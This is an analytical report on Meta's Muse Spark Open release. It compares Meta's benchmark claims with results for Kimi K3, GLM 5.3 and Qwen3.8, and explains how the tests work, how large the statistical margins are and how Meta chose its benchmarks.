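# Muse Spark Open against Chinese open-weight models: Meta's benchmark claims and independent results

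## Meta's claim, the models compared and how the launch was reported

Muse Spark Open is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and other data to write, answer questions and operate software. Meta, the American company behind Facebook and Instagram, released it for anyone to download on 15 October 2026. The company's main claim is in the title of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). An AFP news agency report, published in The Straits Times as *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), attributed to Meta the bolder claim that the model rivals, and sometimes beats, those of the Chinese developers who have come to dominate the market for open-weight models.

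Meta's own figures support the bolder claim on some tests but not on coding. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that, in the results Meta published with the model, Muse Spark Open beats every listed rival at using software tools but loses to the leading Chinese models at coding. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), published in the AI newsletter Interconnects, ranks it behind both Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 overall.

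### Open weights, size and test scores

A model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and ChatGPT on servers they control, and customers send their questions there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so other people can run the model on their own machines and customise it.

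Muse Spark Open is not open-source in the strict sense programmers use, because its new Muse Model License restricts what people can do with it, though journalists often apply the term to such models. According to Riley, the licence prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses and requires products built on the model to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Developers may adapt the model or ship it inside their own software free of charge, but a company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month, a difference that would matter to a mid-sized hosting company. Lambert adds that the terms also cover the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs to train other models.

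Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model with, according to Meta, 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Such a model divides much of its network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.) Muse Spark Open uses about 5% of its parameters for any one token, but all 816 billion must be held in memory. The total therefore largely determines how much hardware the model needs, while the active count matters more for speed and running cost. The context window, the most the model can take in at one time, is 1 million tokens. The model accepts images, audio and video as well as text.

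Meta intends the model for coding and for use as an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. An agent might read a bug report, open the relevant files, change the code, run the program's tests and try again when they fail. Developers compare agents, like other models, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions, time and computing resources during a test. The same model can score higher in one harness than in another. Reasoning effort also affects the score. This setting, with names such as high, xhigh and max, controls how much working a model goes through before it answers. It also matters who publishes a score. Meta's figures for Muse Spark Open are developer-reported because Meta made the model.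 An independent score comes from an organisation that made none of the models in the comparison.

### The models and their dates

AFP named Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM models as the frontrunners among open-weight models worldwide, and Meta put all three families in its table.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion total, 42 billion active |
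| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 16 July 2026 | – |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI (China) | 18 August 2026 | – |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba (China) | – | 2.4 trillion total, 95 billion active |

The dates for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 come from Lambert. Qwen3.8's size comes from its full name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which appears in *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026) by the Chinese technology site 智东西 (Zhidongxi). Qwen3.8 has nearly three times as many parameters as Muse Spark Open and uses more than twice as many on each token, so if Muse Spark Open beat Qwen3.8, it would be beating a much larger model.

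Meta compared a newly released model with rivals that had been out for two and three months. Lambert remarks on this gap, asking where Moonshot and Zhipu have been since the summer. But the model underlying Muse Spark Open is about as old as GLM 5.3, since Riley reports that Meta built the open version from Muse Spark 1.2, released in August. Meta had launched the original Muse Spark in April as a closed model, a break with its earlier open family, Llama.

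Meta had signalled the release by August. International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company would open Muse Spark 1.2, and its full headline mentioned competing with Chinese models. Also in August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. But when Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would open that version. On 12 October, Meta announced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as its new best, and three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open.

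Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training, a late round of training meant to make it harder to misuse. Because the model came out after version 1.3, many observers wrongly suspected that this training had broken it. Lambert thinks it much more likely that the model is version 1.2 with a safety adjustment that lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by about one point. Riley's account of the model's origin supports that reading, as does a remark by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had said at the release of Glimmer that the company was preparing to open version 1.2.

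### Three claims that are easy to run together

Meta calls Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date" in the title and first sentence of its launch post, and Wang repeated the phrase on X. The claim compares the model only with American ones, and the post's prose names no Chinese models. The claim is well supported as of October 2026. In Meta's table, Muse Spark Open scores about twice as high on the agent test JobBench as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scores lower than Inkling. Lambert, who has no stake in Meta's table, also calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American-made open model "by quite some margin".

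Lambert estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam (the first model from the American company Reflection), more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

Most readers got the comparison with China in AFP's words. The agency wrote that Meta claims the model "rivals, and in some cases outperforms, similar products from leading Chinese developers", but did not quote anyone at Meta saying so. Its direct quotations from Wang and from the launch post concern the American ranking, coding and agents, and safeguards. It is unclear from the story whether AFP got the claim from the company or drew it from the results Meta published. Meta's table does show the model outperforming Chinese models in some cases. "Rivals" is harder to check because it sets no margin, and a reader could apply it to a model that trails by two points or by ten.

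Meta's own table shows Muse Spark Open behind Chinese models on two benchmarks that test coding. Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all score higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers coding and other work at a command line, and Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 also score higher on DeepSWE 1.1, a test of software engineering. Meta's launch post did not claim that the model matches the Chinese models at coding. It said the model is "built for coding and agentic work" and "excels at" complex software engineering, among other things, but made no comparison. AFP quoted those phrases a few lines below its sentence about Chinese developers, so someone reading quickly could wrongly conclude that Meta had caught up in programming.

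### Why the headlines disagreed

Within a day of the release, reporters had variously written that Meta's model rivalled its Chinese competitors, trailed them, or might place only seventh in China. Their accounts differed mostly because they had started from different evidence, not because they disagreed on the facts.

AFP's report relied on statements from Meta and its partners, including the launch post and posts on X by Wang, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Apple's chief executive John Ternus, whose company had helped to get the model running on Mac desktops. The report gave no scores. The Straits Times and Deccan Chronicle, in *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), both ran the AFP story under a headline about rivalling Chinese competition, so the two articles count as one source.

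The news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the launch to Chinese readers in *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), crediting Reuters and giving the results from Meta's table. In that table, Muse Spark Open led the listed competitors on JobBench and on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. It trailed Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 on command-line coding, long software-engineering tasks and GDPval-AA, which tests professional work. Phoenix's editors put "America's strongest" in quotation marks in the headline and added that some of the scores trailed those of Chinese models. Riley, writing for the American trade site SiliconANGLE, used the same table and reached much the same verdict in the text, but the headline mentions only the model's size and purpose.

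Two outlets presented the same independent ranking differently. Mousicos (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, written for the site Tech.co, quoted Wang's post and reported the model's score on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that makes no models, publishes the index. 智东西 reported the same score on the same day. Mousicos began with the Western open-weight models that Muse Spark Open had overtaken and mentioned the higher-ranked Chinese models further down. 智东西 listed the Chinese models that scored higher, then went through the coding results in Meta's table, and asked in its headline whether America's strongest would rank only seventh in China. Both accounts represent the ranking fairly, although their headlines seem to contradict each other.

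Mousicos gets one detail wrong, calling the Z.ai model "GLM 5.5." Other reports of the launch list GLM 5.3, and a day later Lambert still treated 5.3 as Z.ai's latest release.

Other outlets focused less on the ranking than on whether Meta was becoming more open or more closed. In the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, Chen (2026) presented Meta's statement as a change of direction, under the title *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The Chinese business outlet Jiemian (界面, 2026) drew on statements by Meta and Wang but chose nearly the opposite emphasis. The second half of its title, *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源*, means that the core, cutting-edge technology stays closed. Both headlines fit what happened, since Meta returned to releasing large open models after a spring and summer of keeping them closed, but the model it released was not its best.

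### Why Meta released a model that is not its strongest

In an interview that 凤凰网 quotes in Chinese, Wang said that Meta does not usually open its most powerful models, for reasons of safety and capability, but thinks it is important to keep releasing good open models and intends to do so. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the reasons as security and performance. Wang does not explain the capability reason in any of these reports.

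The safety reason is easier to follow. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, and can change the filters when someone finds a way round them. A downloaded copy has no such protections unless whoever installs it adds them. Meta gives this reason for the additional safety training in the description published with the weights, which Lambert quotes, and recommends that developers add their own guardrails. Meta also says that the model met its internal risk framework's thresholds for release and that a full evaluation report will follow.

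Wang's reasons for releasing the model were partly national. In the interview, Wang argued that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that those models should come from the United States. Kitson reports that Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and regards foreign adoption of its core principles as a good outcome. This helps to explain why Meta would want to claim the best American open model even though it trails Kimi K3. Developers who wanted a strong open model from a US company had few alternatives in October 2026.

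Some reporters contrasted Wang's caution with Zuckerberg's earlier remarks. According to *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), Zuckerberg had told the Sources podcast five weeks earlier that it was extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models and not make them public. IT之家 calls the two positions complete opposites. That slightly overstates the conflict, since a company can announce a model and still withhold its weights, as Meta did with Muse Wonder. But Zuckerberg's remark is in some tension with a policy of keeping the best weights in-house.

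Kitson suggests that Meta may also have been motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. Wang did not give this as a reason. Meta may not gain much from the exemption, which covers only models that are truly open-source and pose no systemic risk. Constantin had pointed out in September that it does not cover frontier models. The licence is another obstacle, because Lambert considers its acceptable-use policy alone enough to make Muse Spark Open "extremely not open-source".

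## What Meta's own benchmark table shows

Muse Spark Open's clearest win in Meta's table is on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. It also came first on JobBench, a test of agents on work tasks, but it led GLM 5.3 by only 0.4 points, which is effectively a tie. On both coding tests, it trailed Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 by at least 7 points. The MCP-Atlas result supports the claim that the model beats leading Chinese models, and the JobBench result supports the weaker claim that it matches one of them, but the coding results contradict both claims.

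Meta published the results with almost no commentary. The benchmark section of the launch post only refers readers to a separate report on methods.

The table below covers the five tests that featured most in coverage of the launch. The number in brackets is Muse Spark Open's lead (+) or deficit (−) against that rival. "Higher" or "lower" means the rival scored above or below Muse Spark Open, but reporters did not give its score. A dash marks a comparison they did not report. All scores are developer-reported.

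| Test | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.3 | Qwen3.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 76.4 | 85.0 (−8.6) | 83.9 (−7.5) | 82.0 (−5.6) | Clear deficit |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 60 | 68 (−8) | 67 (−7) | – | Clear deficit |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 1401 | Higher | Higher | Higher | Deficit of unreported size |
| JobBench (work tasks for agents) | 61.8 | Lower | 61.4 (+0.4) | Lower | Near tie with GLM 5.3 |
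| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 89.2 | Lower | Lower | 84.5 (+4.7) | Clear lead |

On the four tests where the order of all four models is known, Muse Spark Open came either first or last.

### Coding

Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Kimi K3 scored 85.0. If the scores are percentages of tasks completed, Muse Spark Open failed 23.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 failed 15%, so Meta's model failed more than one and a half times as often. It also failed about 47% more often than GLM 5.3 and 31% more often than Qwen3.8. A developer who has to find and repair an agent's failed work would notice the difference.

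On DeepSWE 1.1, the gaps in points are about the same, but they are slightly smaller relative to the failure rates, which were high for all the models. Muse Spark Open failed 40% of the tasks, against 32% for Kimi K3 and 33% for GLM 5.3.

Qwen3.8's result on DeepSWE is unclear. 智东西 puts it ahead of Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA, but names only Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 as ahead on DeepSWE. Either Qwen3.8 did no better than Muse Spark Open on DeepSWE or Meta had no score for it.

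The coding results deserve extra weight because coding is one of the main things Meta built the model to do. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's team for the PyTorch programming framework, calls the model "coding-optimized". The team describes training it on real developers' work, including long debugging sessions and changes that span many files. The post also advertises "higher first-attempt accuracy" but does not say higher than what. Meta may have meant its own earlier models. The model's coding scores do not suggest an advantage over Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3.

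These results are also the easiest in the table to believe, since Meta had no commercial reason to make its new model look worse than its rivals. The real deficit may be larger. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) points out that Meta ran the competitors in its own harness, and that Z.ai and Moonshot both report higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models than Meta does.

### Tool use

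The order reverses on MCP-Atlas, where a model must work out which software tools a request needs without being told. Muse Spark Open scored 89.2 and Qwen3.8 scored 84.5. The 4.7-point lead is smaller than any of the known coding deficits, but because both scores are close to the maximum, it means Meta's model failed about 30% less often (10.8% against 15.5%).

Muse Spark Open beat Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 on this test too, though neither Riley nor 凤凰网 reports by how much.

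Muse Spark Open did this with far fewer parameters than Qwen3.8 or Kimi K3, so size cannot explain its lead. Aleinikov gives Kimi K3's total as 2.8 trillion, nearly three and a half times Muse Spark Open's. Training may explain the lead. PyTorch says the model was trained to plan its steps, act, check the result and correct itself over long tasks, and lists reliable tool calling among its strengths.

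Meta advertises "leading agentic capabilities" in its launch post, a broader claim than this result supports. The description fits Muse Spark Open's performance on MCP-Atlas, but fixing software at a command line also requires an agent to use tools over many steps, and the model came last of the four at that kind of work. Meta's table gives a reason to prefer Muse Spark Open for operating a company's calendar, database and email, but not for maintaining the company's code.

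### Professional work

Meta's table includes two tests of office work. Muse Spark Open came first on JobBench but behind all three Chinese models on GDPval-AA v2.

The JobBench win is too small to mean much. Any benchmark is a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen, and another sample would have produced slightly different scores. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many tasks a test needs before a gap between two models stands out from this kind of chance variation:

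n = 1.96² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of tasks that the two models complete, n is the number of tasks, and 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level. The formula assumes that each task is either passed or failed and that the two models' results are independent. With p at 0.618 and q at 0.614, n is about 114,000. Giving both models the same tasks, as benchmarks do, usually reduces the number needed, but even a tenth as many tasks would be a very large benchmark.

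By the same formula, it would take about 400 tasks to distinguish Muse Spark Open's lead over Qwen3.8 on MCP-Atlas from chance, and between 160 and 400 for its coding deficits, depending on the rival. Muse Spark Open trails Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 on two separate coding tests, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for those deficits.

The GDPval-AA result is harder to judge because the press reports give Muse Spark Open's score, 1401, but not its rivals' scores. The score is a rating like a chess player's, not a percentage. If it follows the usual chess formula, a model rated 20 points higher would produce the better answer in about 53% of direct comparisons, which is close to a tie, while one rated 200 points higher would do so in about 76%. Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher than Muse Spark Open by unknown margins, so GDPval-AA does not support the claim that it beats Chinese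 models at professional work.

Muse Spark Open ranks first of the four models on JobBench but last on GDPval-AA, so the two tests together make a weak case for Meta in office work.

### Knowledge, reasoning and images

智东西 also reports that Muse Spark Open leads on some tests of agents, knowledge and reasoning, and multimodal tasks done with tools. The article does not name the knowledge or multimodal tests or give their scores, so those leads could be as large as the one on MCP-Atlas or as small as the one on JobBench.

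The multimodal result, which comes from testing a model on material such as images as well as text, also needs some care. When a model may use tools, for example to enlarge part of a picture or run a calculation, its score reflects its skill with them as well as its ability to interpret what it sees. Muse Spark Open's MCP-Atlas result suggests that it is unusually good with tools, so a lead on a tool-assisted test is weaker evidence that it understands images better than its rivals do.

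### Why counting wins is misleading

Muse Spark Open beats Kimi K3 on two of the five tests in the table above and loses on three. It has the same record against GLM 5.3. It and Qwen3.8 each win two, with DeepSWE undecided.

Those totals depend heavily on which results are included. Muse Spark Open trails Kimi K3 2–3, but it would lead 4–3, with the same coding results, if the knowledge and multimodal leads that 智东西 mentions are one test each and both are over Kimi K3. Leaving out one of the two coding tests would change the 2–3 count to 2–2.

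A count also gives a small win the same weight as a large loss. Muse Spark Open beat GLM 5.3 by 0.4 points on JobBench and lost to it by 7.5 on Terminal-Bench, so each model gets one win. JobBench would need nearly 19 times the weight of Terminal-Bench for the two results to cancel out in a weighted average. Few people choosing a model would weight the tests that way, especially for a model marketed for its coding.

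The comparison with Qwen3.8 is much closer. Muse Spark Open leads by 4.7 points on MCP-Atlas and trails by 5.6 on Terminal-Bench, so weighting tool use at about 55% and command-line work at 45% would put it slightly ahead. That calculation leaves out GDPval-AA, where Qwen3.8 leads by an unreported amount. Points on different tests are also not strictly interchangeable, so the calculation only shows how much the result depends on the user's needs.

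AFP's claim that Muse Spark Open rivals the models of leading Chinese developers is strongest for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has the smallest known lead over it in coding and clearly loses to it on tool use. The claim is weaker for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, which is level with Muse Spark Open on JobBench but well ahead on both coding tests. It is weakest for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has the highest known score on each coding test and is also ahead on GDPval-AA. AFP's further claim that Meta's model outperforms Chinese ones "in some cases" is true of all three, including Kimi K3, which lost to Muse Spark Open on both JobBench and MCP-Atlas.

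### The American models in the table

Muse Spark Open has a much clearer advantage over the other American models in Meta's table. It scored 61.8 on JobBench, 30.7 points above Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling (31.1) and 34.6 above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (27.2). Riley describes the score as more than twice Inkling's, but it is slightly less, since twice 31.1 is 62.2. No plausible change in the harness or the sample of tasks would close a gap of 30 points. Muse Spark Open also beat both models on MCP-Atlas, where it finished ahead of every model Meta listed.

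Muse Spark Open's margins are very large on the one test with reported scores, which supports calling it the most capable model in the country even though the claim rests on only two tests. The most likely challenger that week was Reflection's Beam. According to Lambert, Reflection had announced Beam's scores but had not released its weights when Meta published a smarter model that people could download.

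Inkling trailed GLM 5.3 by 30.3 points on JobBench, so Muse Spark Open's near tie on that test closed a very large gap. Lambert's overall assessment is more cautious. Lambert estimates that the week's releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models roughly in half, and that for users who need top performance, American models went from largely irrelevant to "behind but relevant".

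## How the chosen tests work and what the choice leaves out

Some rows of Meta's table deserve much more trust than others because the tests differ in size. Muse Spark Open's clear win on MCP-Atlas is based on 1,000 tasks, but its near tie on JobBench is based on only 65, and its deficits on Terminal-Bench are based on 89. The tests also reward different things. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July for an earlier model in the family, describes how all five work.

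| Test | Maker | Tasks | How a model earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Stanford University and the Laude Institute | 89 | Every automatic check succeeds |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Datacurve | 113 | The code passes hand-written tests |
| MCP-Atlas | Scale AI | 1,000 | It completes a request using the right tools |
| JobBench | The JobBench authors | 65 | Another AI model grades the work |
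| GDPval-AA | Artificial Analysis, with tasks by OpenAI | 220 | Its work wins blind comparisons |

Meta's July description of GDPval-AA gives no version number, whereas the October results are for version 2.

### The coding tests

A Terminal-Bench task gives an agent a written instruction and a command line, and the agent types commands until it signals that the job is done. The tasks cover software engineering, data handling and system administration, and they are public. Each comes with a fixed software environment, automatic checks and a worked solution, according to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the documentation for a version of the test on a UK government code site.

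An agent passes a task only if every check succeeds, so one that moved a database correctly but misnamed one file could score zero, the same as one that gave up at once. That is reasonable for work where a half-finished job is useless, but the scores don't show whether Muse Spark Open's extra failures were near misses or complete failures.

Some of the tasks have been faulty. On 6 May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. Nine tasks had depended on outside software or websites that later changed. Eight had allowed too little computing power or time for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. In the others, the instructions did not match the checks. For example, the instructions for query-optimize required a database query written in PostgreSQL, but the checks required the output of a different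 system, Spark SQL, so an agent could fail because it followed the instructions.

Most of the models that the team tested on both versions scored higher on the new one. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, run in the Claude Code harness, gained the most, at 12.1%. Faults in the old version had therefore lowered at least one model's score by about as much as the gap between Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3, and scores from before May are not comparable with Meta's.

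Many of the repairs came from users' reports, and the team singles out Z.ai, whose corrected version of the test contributed to 11 of the 28. It is a little awkward that Z.ai helped to fix the test, because its model GLM 5.3 is in Meta's table. But a repair that lets a correct solution pass should help every model, and Kimi K3, not GLM 5.3, comes first on the test in that table.

DeepSWE tests longer programming jobs. Datacurve's staff wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, along with the tests that check the solutions. Some older coding benchmarks used bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects, so a model might have seen the answer during training. New tasks avoid that at first, but Datacurve keeps a public repository for the benchmark, and developers may train later models on material from it. For its July results, Meta cut the agents off from the internet, so they could not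 look anything up during the test.

The two coding tests, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, check only whether the finished software behaves correctly, so an agent can pass with code that a colleague would find hard to read or refuse to merge. Artificial Analysis now uses a coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, that adds a quality rubric to the automatic tests.

### The tool-use and office-work tests

MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers the model a list of tools, such as "search the calendar" or "add a row to this table". MCP-Atlas uses 36 real servers with 220 tools in total. In an invented example, a user might ask which of last month's customers are due a refund, and the model would have to find the orders in one system, look up the refund policy in another and do the arithmetic.

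MCP-Atlas tests a different skill from Terminal-Bench. Its tools already exist, and the difficulty is in choosing and combining them. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line and often has to write missing code itself and debug it. A model could easily be better at using existing tools than at writing and debugging code, which makes the reversal in Meta's table less surprising.

Muse Spark Open's best result is on MCP-Atlas, a test made by Scale AI. In July, Meta took its MCP-Atlas results from Scale AI and did not run the test itself. Scale AI is less independent of Meta than an outside tester would normally be. Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI and ran it until he joined Meta in 2025, when Meta also bought 49% of the company. There is no sign that Scale AI favoured Meta's models, and the tie does not make the result wrong.

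JobBench has 65 tasks from 35 white-collar occupations, an average of fewer than two per occupation. The JobBench team ran the test for the July results, and Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, graded every competitor's work. Even with the same grader for all, the scores could favor a model that writes reports in a certain style. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem, because Muse Spark Open's 0.4-point lead over GLM 5.3 equals about a quarter of the credit for one task.

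In GDPval-AA, models produce finished files, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Its 220 tasks, which OpenAI has published, cover 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Two example tasks from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) show the range. In one, a mechanical engineer at an aerospace firm needs a draft PDF report on airflow around an experimental wing, with tables of results and preliminary recommendations. In the other, a sound engineer has to correct the mistakes in a bass guitar part without losing the recording's rough 1970s quality.

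No automatic check could settle whether a bass part has kept its 1970s quality. Artificial Analysis therefore compares two models' files for the same task, without revealing which model made which, and records the winner. It turns the results into chess-style ratings, called Elo ratings. The expected share of comparisons that model A wins against model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

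E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give E = 0.5, or an even chance, and a lead of 100 points gives 0.64. Adding the same number to every rating would not change E, so a rating of 1401 means little by itself. Ratings also measure preference rather than quality, so the better of two reports may still be one that an employer would send back.

Ratings from different dates need care for the same reason. In the September table on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* product page, Muse Spark 1.2 has a GDPval-AA v2 rating of 1615, which is 214 points higher than Muse Spark Open's rating in October. Under the formula, that gap would mean that version 1.2 wins 77% of comparisons with the open model. This is hard to reconcile with Lambert's view that the open model is version 1.2 with a safety adjustment that lowered its Intelligence Index score by about one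 point. Artificial Analysis may have shifted the scale between the two dates, Meta may have run the models differently, or the safety training may have reduced performance on office work more than the index shows.

### How much of a gap could be chance

Because a benchmark is only a sample of the possible tasks, every score on it has a margin of error. If a model has a probability p of passing a randomly chosen task, and gets one attempt at each of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is:

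SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This is roughly how far a score typically lands from the one that the model would get on an endless supply of similar tasks.

On Terminal-Bench, Muse Spark Open's 76.4% corresponds to 68 passes out of 89, and Kimi K3's 85.0% to about 76. The formula gives standard errors of 4.5 points for Muse Spark Open and 3.8 for Kimi K3. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.9 points, so the 8.6-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out luck, so one attempt at each task would not be enough to show that Kimi K3 is better.

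In July, Meta gave the model five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and averaged the results. Averaging helps because a model's output varies, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. With 445 attempts across the 89 tasks and no other source of error, the standard errors of the two scores would be at most 2.0 and 1.7 points, and the gap would be more than three standard errors. So if Meta followed the same procedure in October, Kimi K3 would very probably come out ahead again on the same tasks.

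But five attempts at 89 tasks tell us less than one attempt at 445 different tasks would. If the 89 happen to suit Kimi K3, repeating them won't remove that advantage. Published figures for OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini model show how much repetition usually helps. Inspect Evals put the standard error at 5.0 points for a single run, compared with 2.5 for the result on the official leaderboard, where five runs are normal.

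Task-by-task results can also sharpen the comparison. Suppose Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 passed the same 66 tasks, Muse Spark Open alone passed another two, and Kimi K3 alone passed another ten. Their totals would still be 68 and 76, but only the 12 tasks where they disagreed would help show which model is better. Equally good models would split 12 disagreements at least as unevenly as ten to two only about 4% of the time. If the same totals came from 28 disagreements, split 18 to 10, that chance would be about 18%. The scores in Meta's table fit either case, so telling them apart would require the results for individual tasks.

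On DeepSWE, which provides a second sample of tasks, the 8-point gap between Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 is only about 1.3 standard errors, again counting one attempt per task. But the average gap over the two tests is 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.3. That is 1.9 standard errors, close to the usual threshold for significance even without counting the repeated attempts. The same calculation for GLM 5.3 gives 1.7 standard errors. Different people wrote the two sets of tasks, so it is unlikely that both happen to suit the Chinese models.

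Tests can agree and still share an error. In July, Meta used a harness limited to typed commands for both coding tests. If such a harness suits one company's models better than another's, the score gaps on both tests will be wrong in the same direction, however many tasks the tests include.

On the tool-use test MCP-Atlas, Muse Spark Open's 4.7-point lead over Qwen3.8 is much less likely to be luck than any of its known coding deficits. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, so the lead is about three standard errors. On JobBench, if each task were scored as pass or fail, the standard error of the gap between Muse Spark Open and GLM 5.3 would be about 8.5 points, more than 20 times the size of the lead. The 30-point lead over Inkling is more than three and a half standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

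### Which tests Meta chose

None of this helps if Meta picked the tests because its model does well on them. A developer can run 20 benchmarks and publish only the five best results, all of them accurate. Meta listed 19 tests in July, counting two versions of one computer-use test separately, and had many to choose from in October.

Some evidence supports this. MCP-Atlas and JobBench were known strengths of the Muse Spark family three months before the open model came out. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Muse Spark 1.1 a pass rate of 88.1% on MCP-Atlas, compared with 83.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same article places Muse Spark 1.1 a tier below the best models in overall intelligence. A high score on MCP-Atlas is therefore a poor guide to a model's general ability, and Meta had good reason to expect the open model to score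 well on it too.

The article's summary says Muse Spark 1.1 also topped JobBench, but its own figures put the model second with 54.7%, behind Claude Fable 5 with 57.4%. Meta's July report compared the model with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but left out Fable 5, the one model that had beaten it on JobBench. Muse Spark's strength on the test was more obvious by September, when Meta reported a score of 61.6 for Muse Spark 1.2. That was 16 points above OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, even though GPT 5.6 Sol led it by 18 points on DeepSWE.

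MCP-Atlas is also the only one of the five tests missing from that September table. Meta used it in July, left it out in September and brought it back in October, when it was the model's clearest win. The timing looks convenient for Meta, but Scale AI, which Meta had relied on for the scores, may not have tested the September competitors in time.

The case for an innocent choice is stronger on the other three tests, because Meta has been losing on two of them, Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA, since the spring. If it had wanted only flattering results, it would have dropped both long before October. In April, the original Muse Spark scored 59.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 against 75.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and trailed the same model by 245 rating points on GDPval-AA, according to the blog llmx-tech. Meta itself admitted to "current performance gaps" in coding and long agent tasks. At the time, its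 model was best at health questions and at interpreting images, according to *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

Meta could also have shown a better Terminal-Bench score. In September it reported 82.9 for Muse Spark 1.2. Reusing that figure for the open version would have put Muse Spark Open just ahead of Qwen3.8 and only about two points behind Kimi K3, but Meta published 76.4. Meanwhile, the DeepSWE score rose from 55.0 for version 1.2 to 60 for the open model. The two models are supposed to be nearly identical, and chance would produce differences of about this size between single runs. The differences are rather large for averages of five runs, so Meta may also have changed something about the test, such as the computing limits.

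Meta's use of Terminal-Bench 2.1 is open to fair criticism. By October, Artificial Analysis had moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks, and listed version 2.1 among its legacy tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Version 2.1 was becoming too easy to separate the best models. After the May repairs, every task had been solved by at least one model, and in Meta's September table both Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 88.8. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a weaker one can look closer to them than it is. The older version may therefore have made Meta's deficit look smaller, although it could not have put Meta ahead.

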